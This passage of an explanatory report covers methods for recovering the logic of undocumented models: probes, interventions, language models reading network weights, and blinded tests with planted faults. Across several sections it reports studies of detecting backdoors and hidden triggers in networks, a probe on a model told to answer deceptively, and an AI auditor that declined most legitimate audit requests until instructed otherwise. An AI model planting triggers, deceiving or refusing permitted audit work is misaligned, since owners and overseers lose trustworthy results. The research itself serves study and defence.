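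selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

For the lender's network, the investigator could flip a coin for each possible number of months in the job and use the result to label every applicant with that number. Suppose a linear probe predicts age correctly 80 per cent of the time and the coin-flip labels 55 per cent of the time, while a larger probe scores 83 and 75 per cent. The larger probe predicts age more accurately, but its selectivity is 8 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they probed for parts of speech.

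Some recent papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models, with probes that sorted the evidence given to a model into three categories. Accuracy was between 69 and 91 per cent with real labels and averaged 33 per cent, the level expected by chance, with shuffled ones. This is a weak test, because no probe could learn anything from completely shuffled labels that would apply to new examples.

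A better control preserves the shortcut that a probe might be using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random helpful state above a random unhelpful one, where 0.5 is guessing. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had detected more than position.

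The lender's investigator has the same problem with months in the job, a network input that tends to rise with age. Shuffling the age labels among applicants with the same number of months would show whether the activations contain any information about age beyond what can be inferred from months in the job.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, which may be left over from earlier processing. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing that information and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal changed the behaviour.

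Another kind of intervention copies a value from one case to another. If v is the probe's direction (its weights, rescaled to length one), the investigator replaces an applicant's activations h with

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

and lets the network finish its calculation. This gives a 40-year-old applicant, say, a 22-year-old's value along the probe's direction and leaves the rest alone. If the score hardly changes over many such pairs, the network makes little use of that direction. The test is valuable because age is not on the form, so the investigator cannot change it in a query.

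Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used this method on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. They trained probes on 8,000 prompts to predict a person's year of birth from the activations at the end of the person's name. They then swapped values between people and checked whether the model's prediction moved to the other person's decade of birth. The probe that was most accurate on the training data, an ordinary least-squares fit, had virtually no effect in this test, with a squared error of 13.7, the same as for no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction chosen directly for its effect in swaps reduced it to 6.4.

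The reason lies in how least squares sets the weights. Along each independent direction in the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 0.8, so its weight is 0.2. Another direction barely varies, with variance 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.0001 by chance. Its weight is 1, so the probe points mostly in a direction the network ignores. With λ/n at 0.1, the first weight is still about 0.2 but the second falls to 0.001.

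Testing on held-out data would have shown that the least-squares probe was bad in Llama, where its error on new people was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalised probe. It would not have shown this in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, where the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on new data but had almost no effect on the output. They recommend trying several values of λ and choosing the one that works best in interventions. Even then the effect was partial, and they tested only one large model and only numerical properties.

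A direction in a model's activations can affect the output even if most of the direction's components do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into recurring patterns called features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing sets of features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. An investigator who listed the probe's top features as the model's reasons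 would mostly have been wrong.

Interventions can mislead too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network depends on a property, because the same information may remain along other directions. The investigator should train a new probe after the removal and check whether it can detect the property. Large edits can also push activations to values that no real input produces, so copying values from real cases is safer. In the recovered specification, the investigator should write "the activations contain information about age" if the evidence comes from a probe, and "the score depends on age" only if an intervention changed the score.

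### Whether language models can read weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could read a network's weights directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout without tools. They also had Astra edit 0.016 per cent of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

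Critics responded within days. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out that Astra identified the games from raw weights but wrote Python programs to work on Qwen. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objected that the prompt had labelled the game network's inputs, for example as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python were enough to calculate which board squares influenced the network's output, and Goedecke thought a person could recognise most of the games from the resulting picture. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, noted that some of the eight experiments covered thousands of trials while others rested on three or four correct answers.

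In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated reading from calculating. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict whether simulated patients would die after a type of stroke. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra could not guess the relationship from general knowledge. Astra had to write a readable surrogate, and Liu and Yang counted the relationship as recovered if the surrogate gave it the right direction and at least half its strength.

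Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights, five of six at 1,217 weights and four of six at 3,457. At 3,457 weights, one surrogate for a network with no planted relationship did worse than a constant answer would have. Astra reported that it could not do the calculations it had planned, so it had worked out the network's slope around one typical patient and applied it to everyone. When it could run calculations, it recovered all 39 planted relationships, in networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without one. It did equally well when it could see only the network's predictions.

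Astra was reading the function that the weights compute, not just patterns in the numbers. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half the units, which changed every weight but not the function. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths. It also reported small bumps in the networks' functions that came from noise in training. A description of the model should include these bumps, but a reader could mistake them for facts about patients.

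Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, also found that calculation was the obstacle. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to work out the outputs of toy transformers of about 2,000 weights. When it had to calculate one block of the transformer in a single pass, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent, a level it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five passes, one for each multiplication by a set of weights, and had ordinary code do the rest. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent on new transformers.

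### Reading or recognising

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether correct answers might come from familiarity with public data. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image-recognition networks with about 125,000 parameters each, but no tools or class names. With about 90 per cent confidence, the model correctly identified the training data of two networks as CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. It also noticed that the output weights split the classes into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals.

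Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Claude found the groups in their new positions but still named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it described three vehicle outputs as four-legged animals. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. It also said that all three networks trained on photographs of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10. For a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, it said with 70 per cent confidence that the images were photographs of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog".

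Some of its arithmetic was impressive. For example, it correctly worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. But it reported examining the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle ones. Ahmed ran most tests once, and these networks were far larger than those Astra could read without tools, so the results do not show what Claude could do with a calculator.

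Other tests confirm that language models can get information from weights. When the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game experiment, identification accuracy fell to chance after researchers shuffled the weights. Smaller models may lack this ability. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B which of six shapes a network encoded. The model chose correctly 58 times out of 60 when the prompt named the shape. When it had to use the weights, it chose correctly only 11 times, compared with 10 expected from guessing.

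A language model may make the same mistake with an undocumented credit model as with the satellite network, because it has learned what usually lowers a credit score. An investigator can guard against this by numbering the inputs instead of naming them, and by running the credit model to check each claim.

### Finding faults in the weights

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written protocol of four rules as well as the weights. Their networks, with 433 to 4,801 parameters, decided whether a radiotherapy planning request should go to a physicist. Of the 18 flawed networks in the main test, 12 had learned to ignore one of the rules, three applied a dose threshold off by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and three had a hidden trigger that made them pass certain bad requests.

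Working without tools, Claude identified the broken rule in 16 networks, including all 15 without a trigger. When Nusrat and Nusrat withheld the weights, it guessed the same rule every time and got the direction of the error wrong, so the weights had made a difference. Claude removed every fault it had found by changing a median of three parameters per network. Random edits of the same number and size left an average error of 51 per cent in the affected cases. By contrast, *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading and editing weights, concluded that language models are still not precise enough for targeted repairs.

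The faults were visible without a language model. A network that ignores a rule tends to have small weights on that rule's inputs, and comparing their sizes identified the ignored rule in all 12 networks. The shifted threshold was also easy to calculate. A hidden unit that compares the spinal cord's dose limit with the lowest achievable dose switches on when the gap exceeds

−10b / w

where b is the unit's constant, w is its weight, and the 10 reverses the scaling of the inputs. If b is −0.26 and w is 1, the unit ignores any gap under 2.6 gray. In the three faulty networks, the earliest such unit switched on between 2.5 and 2.7 gray, compared with 0.03 or less in the others. But Nusrat and Nusrat chose these calculations knowing which faults to look for, while Claude did not know.

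Claude was much less reliable on healthy networks. It cleared two of five without being pressed for an answer, tentatively cleared a third after running out of time, wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. This unreliability matters to an owner who wants to know whether a model is safe to keep. If the model is undocumented, the owner may also have no protocol to compare it with, which makes the task harder.

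Kabra and colleagues had a similar problem with false alarms. They trained their language model to answer questions about harmless oddities in weights, then tested it on 50 clean transformers and 50 with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a chosen output. Its AUROC was 0.93 on standard backdoors and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of clean models. At these rates, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, about one flag in 22 would be correct.

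### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

When the owner uses a language model that a vendor keeps closed, the investigator has no weights or activations to study, and may have to examine an open model instead. Chlenski and colleagues, whose comparison of eleven models came up earlier, set out three levels at which a stand-in S might agree with a target T. The observational level compares answers:

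prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

where r² is the squared correlation across questions and ℓ is the log-odds that a model gives to "yes" over "no". The causal level compares the effects of removing a sentence:

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

where Δℓ is the resulting change in log-odds. The structural level compares the models' internals. Removing a sentence changes the final activations by Δz, and its effect on the answer is

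Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

Here v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no", ‖ ‖ means length, and the cosine is 1 if the change points along v and 0 if it is at right angles to v. Suppose removing a sentence moves the activations of each of two models by 10 units, and v has length 1 in both. If the cosine is 0.3 in the first model and −0.05 in the second, the log-odds change by 3 and −0.5. The activations move equally far in both models, but the sentence supports "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

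This is close to what Chlenski and colleagues found. Among five open models, median agreement was 0.84 on the size of the internal change but only 0.20 on its direction. Agreement on attention, which measures how much a model draws on each part of the text, was 0.90. But attention in an open model explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how removing sentences affected other models' answers. Neither matching answers nor similar internals therefore showed that two models relied on the same sentences. Measurement noise cannot explain this sentence-level result, because repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better. The disagreement was greater for single words, where attribution fidelity fell from 0.45 to 0.17 while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72.

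A stand-in model can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for choosing by word overlap and 29 per cent for chance. In the other cases it was right 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict whether it had picked the right sentence.

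An investigator can measure attribution fidelity on the owner's texts if the vendor's service returns probabilities for each answer. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models because the services for those models did not return probabilities. For such models, the investigator can still remove sentences and see whether the answer changes, but this will miss effects too small to change it.

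## Tests on models with planted faults

An investigator who has written an account of an undocumented model usually cannot tell what the account leaves out. Even a surrogate with high fidelity can be wrong about every case where the job field is blank. But researchers can find out how much a method tends to miss by trying it on models whose logic they already know.

Researchers commonly do this by planting a fault in a working model and giving the model to an investigator who does not know what the fault is. For the lender, a researcher might make one copy that fills in a blank job field with 60 months instead of 24, and another that adds points for missed payments instead of deducting them. Some of the models should have no planted fault, because an investigator who reported every conceivable problem would find every planted one.

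### Earlier designs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers to test methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the output. In one network's training pictures, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time with no animal in the picture. The methods correctly highlighted the background. But when the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training pictures, the highlights for those pictures looked much the same as those from a network trained on the right labels.

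They also asked 54 people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. The participants rejected most of the faulty ones because the predictions were visibly wrong, and paid little attention to the highlights. They were less sure about a classifier that relied on backgrounds, even though most noticed that the highlights were in unexpected places.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models could describe whole functions. The researchers wrote more than 2,000 functions, and the models tried to work out what each one did by running it on inputs they chose. Some functions had exceptions, such as one that returned a country's capital unless the country was in South America. The best model, GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately, and it often got the general rule right but missed the exception. Current models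 are much better, but the design is still useful because a planted fault is often an exception of this kind.

### Ways to plant a fault

Planting a fault through the training data imitates how many real faults arise, but the model may not learn what the researcher intended. Nusrat and Nusrat trained radiotherapy networks to apply four rules. They hid a rule by making every training request that broke it also break another, so the network could ignore the hidden rule without making any errors in training. This worked well for most rules. But when they tried to plant a trigger that depended on the size of the area to be treated, one network learned to respond to it almost only when the jaw lay outside that area. Their first networks also had a fault nobody had planted, passing about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure.

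A researcher who plants faults in this way therefore has to test what each model learned before marking anyone's answers. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided the problem by building small networks by hand, so they knew exactly how each one used its inputs. A researcher can also train a model normally and add the fault to its output. The researcher then knows the fault exactly, and the rest of the model keeps the irregularities that come from real data.

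### The stroke models and their faults

Liu and Yang added faults to the outputs of models trained on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained the models on the 11,749 patients who joined by March 1995 and kept later patients for testing. The inputs were 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness.

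They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with some pair terms. Each kind of model predicted either death within six months or death or dependency at six months, which made eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three faulty copies of each, so there were 32 models in total. If f(x) is the clean model's log-odds for a patient, the faulty copy returned

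f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

where δ is the planted fault.

In one copy of each model, δ was −1.0 for a subgroup of patients and zero for everyone else. For example, one model underestimated the risk for patients who had recently taken aspirin and had visible damage on a brain scan. A shift of −1.0 lowers a predicted risk of 30 per cent to 14 per cent.

Another copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor:

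δ(x) = −2 × (f(x) − f(x_ref))

Here x_ref is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". Suppose a patient's log-odds are −0.7 when drowsy and −1.5 otherwise, so drowsiness adds 0.8. The fault subtracts 1.6 from the drowsy value, giving −2.3. Drowsiness then lowers the predicted risk from 18 to 9 per cent instead of raising it to 33 per cent.

The remaining copy had an implausible step, in which δ was +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. One model, for instance, added 1.0 to the log-odds of every patient over 69.

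### Blinding and scoring

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could run calculations and get the model's predictions for any inputs it chose, but could not see the weights or the patients' records. Liu and Yang gave the models random names. Before the first run, they fixed error messages in the tool that exposed the code that added the fault. They later checked Astra's 1,219 calls to the tool and found no attempts to look inside it.

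The prompt asked Astra to list subgroups with the wrong predicted risk, risk factors that worked in the wrong direction, and steps with no medical basis. Liu and Yang had planted faults of these kinds, but the prompt did not say so.

They fixed the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them. To find a reversal, Astra had to name the risk factor. To find a step, it had to give the right input and direction, and a cut-off within 10 per cent of the input's usual range. To find a subgroup, it had to report a shift of −0.5 or lower and describe a group that overlapped enough with the planted one:

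overlap = patients in both groups / patients in either group

The overlap had to be at least 0.5. If the planted group had 1,000 patients, Astra's had 1,200, and 800 were in both, the overlap would be 800/1,400, or 0.57, which is enough.

Astra could also report problems that Liu and Yang had not planted, so the program checked each report against the model. A reported subgroup or step passed if the model showed a shift of at least 0.25 in the reported direction, enough to raise a risk of 30 per cent to about 35 per cent. A claim that a risk factor worked backwards passed if the factor lowered predicted risk on average.

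### How well Astra described the models

Astra wrote a surrogate for each model it audited. The surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds for the later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for additive surrogates that Liu and Yang fitted as an analyst might. Astra's surrogate matched better on 28 of the 32 models. Both kinds did worst on the neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941 for Astra's surrogates and 0.925 for the additive ones.

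However, Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. About 25 of Astra's terms were products of two inputs, while the analyst's surrogate had only two interactions. Liu and Yang had no scripted surrogate of similar length to compare with Astra's, so the result does not show that Astra chose its terms especially well. A formula with 128 terms is easy to test but too long for an owner to read and approve.

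Access to the weights made little difference. When Astra audited the two clean neural networks with their weights loaded into its tool, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. This agrees with Liu and Yang's earlier simulations and is good news for owners whose vendors will not release a model's code, though it would not apply to an owner who can make only a few queries.

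### Which planted faults it found

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on a model always agreed, so repeating them added almost no information. Liu and Yang allowed for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m is the number per model and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. With n at 72, m at 3 and ρ at 1, the effective number is 24, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate is 80 to 99 per cent.

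Astra missed only one fault, a reversed risk factor in a logistic regression, and it missed it in all three runs. The factor was visuospatial disorder, which affects how patients perceive space. In the clean model, it added only 0.29 to the log-odds, while the other reversed factors added between 0.44 and 1.75. Astra may therefore be less reliable at finding small faults, but one missed fault is not enough to show how small a fault must be for Astra to miss it.

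Liu and Yang also wrote an audit script that used only queries and no language model. It searched for subgroups, measured the largest step in each continuous input and checked the direction of ten established risk factors. It found all 24 faults. The comparison favours the script, because they knew what kinds of fault to look for and gave it the risk factors, while Astra had to rely on its medical knowledge. Even so, a script is probably the better first step for an investigator who already suspects a particular kind of fault.

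### False alarms

Astra reported 1,132 problems, far more than the 24 that Liu and Yang had planted, even allowing for three runs per model. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 of those (60 per cent) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10 per cent to fail. After seeing this result, they sorted the failed reports by whether the model did anything like what Astra had described.

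| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something the model did, but on a small scale. The small steps had a median size of 0.15, enough to turn a 30 per cent risk into 33 per cent. All of them came from the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, whose outputs always move in steps. An owner of such a model needs to know that its output moves in steps, but would gain little from a list of every step.

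The program could not find what was described in 15 per cent of the reports. This average is low mainly because most reports were about steps, where the figure was 9 per cent. It was 33 per cent for subgroups and 55 per cent for claims that a risk factor worked backwards, which are the claims most likely to alarm an owner. At least 21 of the 22 of these claims that passed were about planted reversals, so at most one of Astra's others did.

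The order of Astra's list helped somewhat. Astra listed the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of those 21 runs, and in 11 the program could not find it.

Suppose an owner has 100 models, ten of which have a serious fault like the planted ones, and reads only the first problem that Astra lists for each. At the rates in this study, the owner would see the serious fault in nine of the ten faulty models. Astra would also list a problem for about 79 of the other 90, so only about one in ten of the problems the owner reads would be a serious fault.

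Not all the rest would be false alarms in the ordinary sense, because Liu and Yang's "clean" models had no planted fault but were trained on real data and may have had faults of their own. Tests that plant faults in realistic models generally have this weakness, since nobody knows every fault the models contain.

Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each report against the model before a person reads it. This requires only more queries, and in their study it would have cut the number of checkable reports from 1,089 to 434. The owner still has to choose how large an effect must be to matter. None of the script's 45 reports failed the check, but this is no guide to how many false alarms to expect, because the script used the same measures as the check, with thresholds at least as strict.

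### Describing a model and learning about patients

Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect. Some of these could have been noise from training, like the bumps in the simulated networks, so Liu and Yang checked them on the patients who joined the trial later. They added each relationship to a regression on all 25 inputs and counted it as holding if its effect was in the stated direction and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero.

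They compared Astra's relationships with those from a regression scan, which searched the training data directly for the strongest patterns. They also tested random pairs of inputs and the models' strongest interactions, as measured by a standard statistic.

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Also held in training data | Of those, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
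| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Models' strongest interactions | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The gap between 11 and 28 per cent makes Astra look worse than it was, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Astra and the scan did about equally well on the fairer comparison, which includes only relationships that had also held in the training data. But Astra's list added little to the scan's. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship once per outcome, 19 of Astra's had passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those. Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only slightly better than guessing.

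A relationship found in several models may not be real either. In their earlier simulations, Liu and Yang trained three networks on different samples from one group of simulated patients. All three networks contained an interaction between two laboratory values, although the values did not interact in their effect on the patients' risk. Astra correctly described the interaction as a feature of the networks. That is the right answer for an owner who wants to know why the model gives certain scores, but finding out what happens to patients requires testing the relationship on outcome data.

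### Other recent tests

One fault in the same simulations came from bad records. Liu and Yang trained a network on data in which deaths among women farmers over 65 were under-recorded, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs, using queries or weights and a calculator. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct records. A script that tried every combination of up to three conditions, with an optional age limit, found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70.

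An automated auditor may also decline to answer. When Astra had no calculator and only a one-sentence system instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often because the request did not define what counted as a distortion. When instructed to choose a reasonable definition and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. Users should record refusals separately so that nobody mistakes them for findings of no problems.

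Nusrat and Nusrat limited Claude Opus 5.5 to 150 queries per network and gave it the written rules but no weights. It found the fault in all five networks that ignored a rule or had a shifted threshold, and it correctly reported no fault in the one fault-free network in this test. It found only one of three hidden triggers, and the range it gave for that trigger was 4.5 times too wide. A fault that affects a narrow range of inputs is hard to find with so few queries, however well the auditor chooses them.

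Several faults in one model can make each other harder to detect. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 image-recognition models that each depended on something irrelevant, such as a beach behind a bird. Their agent's descriptions were less accurate when they made this dependence weaker.

They also built ten models that depended on two features. The agent identified both features in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five where either one was enough. It probably stopped looking once it found one explanation that worked. The agent used a language model from 2024, but a human investigator could easily make the same mistake. Repairs also become harder as faults accumulate, even when the code is available. In Wu, Qiang and colleagues' *BuggyMLE* (2026), the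 best repair rate for machine-learning programs fell from 95 per cent with one bug to 9 per cent in the hardest group, which had up to 60 bugs.

### How far the results apply

Liu and Yang's success rate applies to large, simple faults, one per model, of kinds named in the prompt. They did not test whether Astra would notice a kind of fault that nobody had mentioned, where it would have the greatest advantage over a script. The lender's treatment of blank fields is one example, but a fault of that kind could not have occurred in Liu and Yang's models because they filled in all missing values before training.

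The tests also used only one auditor and one set of patients. The stroke trial is public and well studied, so Astra may have known some of its results. That could have helped it guess which relationships would hold in later patients, but is less likely to have helped it find randomly placed faults.

Artificial faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the training method still strongly affected whether tools that read activations could detect the quirk. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training than when they added them afterwards,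 as most tests do. The study did not cover models like the lender's or investigations that use only queries, but it shows that a detection method's success can depend on how the researcher planted the fault.

An investigator can reduce these doubts by planting faults in the model under investigation. Adding δ to the outputs requires only query access, so a colleague could write a small program that passes on the lender's scores but lowers them for a group kept secret from the investigator. If the investigator finds a shift of 50 points but misses one of 10, they can state in the recovered specification that 10-point faults may remain.

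## Writing the findings down and reviewing them with stakeholders

The formulas Astra wrote for the stroke models are too long for most owners to approve or reject. A doctor who disagreed with one would have had trouble saying which part was wrong. The investigator therefore has to break a surrogate into separate claims, each short enough for one person to check and specific enough to be proved wrong. Each claim needs its evidence, the range of inputs it covers, a confidence level and a test that could refute it.

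### From a fitted rule to a claim

Suppose an investigator fits a surrogate to 2,000 of the invented lender's past applications, and its term for months in the job (M) is

0.498 × min(M, 60.4)

The lender's formula adds 0.5 × min(M, 60) points. The investigator suspects this because a designer is more likely to have chosen a cap of five years than one of 60.4 months. The records cannot show which version is correct, since both give most applicants the same score after rounding.

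It would be tempting to write this up as "stable employment lowers risk". But that is a claim about borrowers, and the scores are no evidence for it. "Months in the job matter" is at least about the model, but hardly any result could refute it. These three claims are better:

- Up to 60 months, each extra month in the job adds half a point to the score.
- Beyond 60 months, extra months do not change the score.
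- An applicant who leaves the field blank gets the same score as one who enters 24 months.

The claims are separate because one can be wrong while the others are right, and because different people may know about them. A maintainer might remember choosing the 24 but know nothing about the cap. The full entry for the second claim could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the investigator writes |
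|---|---|
| Claim | Beyond 60 months in the job, extra months do not change the score |
| Evidence | Surrogate fitted to 2,000 applications from 2025 |
| Range | 60 to 400 months, field filled in, monthly income of 1,000 to 9,000 |
| Confidence | Inferred (test cases not yet run) |
| Refuted by | Any applicant in this range whose score at 60 months differs from the score at a higher number |
| Not known | Why the cap exists |

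The investigator then chooses test cases for which a rival explanation of the model would give a different score, and writes down the predicted scores before running the model. The cases below use an applicant with an income of 4,000, debt payments of 1,200 and one missed payment.

| Months in the job | Score if the claims are right | Score under a rival account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 630 | 627, if only complete years count |
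| 72 | 645 | 651, if there is no cap |
| Blank | 627 | 615, if a blank counts as zero |

These cases cannot show whether the cap is 60 or 61 months, because each month adds only half a point and the software rounds the score. If the applicant's debt payments are changed to 1,195, the unrounded score at 61 months in the job is 645.25 with a cap of 60 and 645.75 with a cap of 61, so the software reports 645 or 646. The investigator should also repeat the cases with other incomes, debts and payment histories, since the half point might apply to only some applicants.

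### What "confirmed" means

*Reversa* (de Macedo and da Costa, 2026), a system of AI agents that read old software and write specifications for it, uses the labels "confirmed", "inferred" and "gap". A claim is "confirmed" if there is direct evidence for it in the code or in something else that people can check. It is "inferred" if it rests on names, recurring patterns or structure. A "gap" is something the agents could not safely determine, so a person has to supply it.

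Reversa reads source code, so "confirmed" means that an agent found code that supports the claim. It does not mean that anyone ran the program to check, or that the owner agreed. De Macedo and da Costa tried the system on a small cash-machine program in the programming language COBOL, which had no automated tests. The agents produced 517 claims and labelled 490 of them confirmed, 24 inferred and 3 gaps. Counting each inferred claim as half, this gives a confidence index of

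(490 + 0.5 × 24) / 517 = 97.1 per cent

The agents assigned the labels themselves and no outsider audited them, so the index does not measure accuracy, as de Macedo and da Costa point out. If 49 of the confirmed claims were wrong, the index would still be 97.1 per cent.

The same project produced 53 test scenarios, which are more useful as evidence. They cover operations such as logging in, withdrawing money and printing a statement. Each is written in Gherkin, a format that gives a starting situation, an action and the expected result. One for the lender might read, "Given an applicant with an income of 4,000, debt payments of 1,200 and one missed payment, when the job field is blank, then the score is 627." An owner can read this without knowing the formula, and a program can run it. De Macedo and da Costa wrote the scenarios to check whether a new version in another language behaves like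 the old one, but they had not finished that testing, so nobody yet knows how many the old program would pass.

They also list ten gaps in the project as a whole and report that people resolved five with a documented decision. This is reasonable when building a replacement, but a recovered specification has to describe what the existing program does, and a decision about what it should do can't supply that. Leaving a gap visible may also do less harm than guessing. De Macedo and da Costa cite an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which wrong documentation made language models worse at understanding code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so.

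An investigator who has only query access can keep the three labels but needs another definition of "confirmed". One workable definition is that the model returned the predicted output for every test case in the stated range, including cases on both sides of each cut-off. The specification should include the definition, because many readers will otherwise assume that "confirmed" means the owner has agreed.

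### Errors that enter with the wording

A written description can misstate a correct rule. In the RICE test, the program for red lights was correct (the car stops within 60 metres), but the English sentence describing it reversed the rule. Paçacı and colleagues made another mistake when they restated the program as logical clauses.

| Distance to red light | Network | Program | Logical clauses | English sentence |
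|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| 80 metres | Go | Go | Stop | Stop |

The clauses also swap the two actions, and they wrongly check whether the number for the red light, rather than the distance, is below 0.6. That number is 1 whenever the light is red, so the condition never holds and the car stops at every distance. An owner who had only the English version would have thought that the network drove through red lights, a dangerous fault that it did not have.

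The same thing could easily happen with the lender's model. Someone who saw the 0.5 in the formula for r might write that a missed payment subtracts half a point, when it subtracts 25.

To catch such errors, the investigator can ask a colleague who has not seen the formula to work out the test cases from the written claims alone, and then compare the colleague's answers with the model's outputs. The test cases should include at least one on each side of every cut-off. In the RICE example, a test at 30 metres would have revealed an error in the English sentence but not in the clauses.

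### Who can confirm what

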